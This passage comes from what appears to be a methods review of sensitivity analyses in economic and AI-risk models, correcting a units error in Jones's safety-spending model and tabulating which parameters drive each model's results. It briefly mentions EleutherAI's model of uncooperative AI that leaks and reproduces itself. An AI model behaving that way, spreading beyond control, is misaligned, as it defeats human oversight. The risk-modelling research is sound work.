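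### Spending on safety

In Jones's simulations, optimal safety spending is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent, with only about 2 percent of runs in between. The average across runs doesn't show this split.

Random draws cannot reveal an error in equations that every simulation shares. The apparent mismatch of units in Jones's equations made all the simulations overstate the value of safety in the same way, and checking one case by hand exposes the problem.

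With matching units, the initial risk of extinction largely decides the result. The table keeps Jones's other baseline values.

| Risk without safety spending | Best spending, share of GDP a year for ten years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 23% |

The level of risk a reader assumes therefore matters more than a modest change to Jones's 65 percent. Jones's model includes a tradeoff between safety and consumption, so a smaller danger justifies less spending. In Gan's reruns, by contrast, the target becomes stricter as the danger falls, so the required productivity stays the same.

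### Comparing the results

The rows for GATE, the coding forecast, and Cunningham and colleagues use results recalculated from the models' equations. The other rows mainly use the modellers' own tests.

| Model | What varied | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|
| GATE (Epoch AI) | Compute for full automation, substitution between tasks | Both, and they reinforce each other |
| Simplified coding forecast | Required uplift, doubling time, shape of the trend | Shape of the trend, then doubling time |
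| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of algorithms and of research effort | The ratio of the two growth rates |
| Ye and colleagues | Size of AI's economic effect, and five other parameters | Economic effect for warming; climate damage among the other five |
| Gan | Length of takeoff, level of risk, how safety research works | Productivity of safety research and how long its results last |
| EleutherAI | Single parameters, then seven at once | Leakage and the reproduction of uncooperative AI |
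| Jones | Risk, value of life, effectiveness of spending | Initial risk and how much spending reduces it |

The most influential parameters in the safety models are also among those with the least data. Researchers can count chips and measure algorithmic progress, but nobody has measured how well uncooperative behaviour spreads or how much of today's safety research will still work on much stronger AI. More precise data on compute would do little to reduce the uncertainty in the results in the last three rows.

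The 2026 system dynamics model of AI governance has not yet had a sensitivity analysis. GATE lets users change almost any parameter, but the Epoch AI paper describes sensitivity analysis over plausible ranges as a possibility. EleutherAI samples many parameters together without dividing the variance among them, so its figure of 35 percent doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from leakage alone and how much from combinations like those in the table above. Other researchers could calculate this from its published equations and ranges.

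Sobol indices would be especially useful for a model that combined an economy with an alignment level. Faster economic growth would pay for more safety research, but it would also pay for more capability research and shorten the time available for both. Whether growth made the simulated world safer would depend on several parameters at once, so changing them one at a time could misstate the effect of each.
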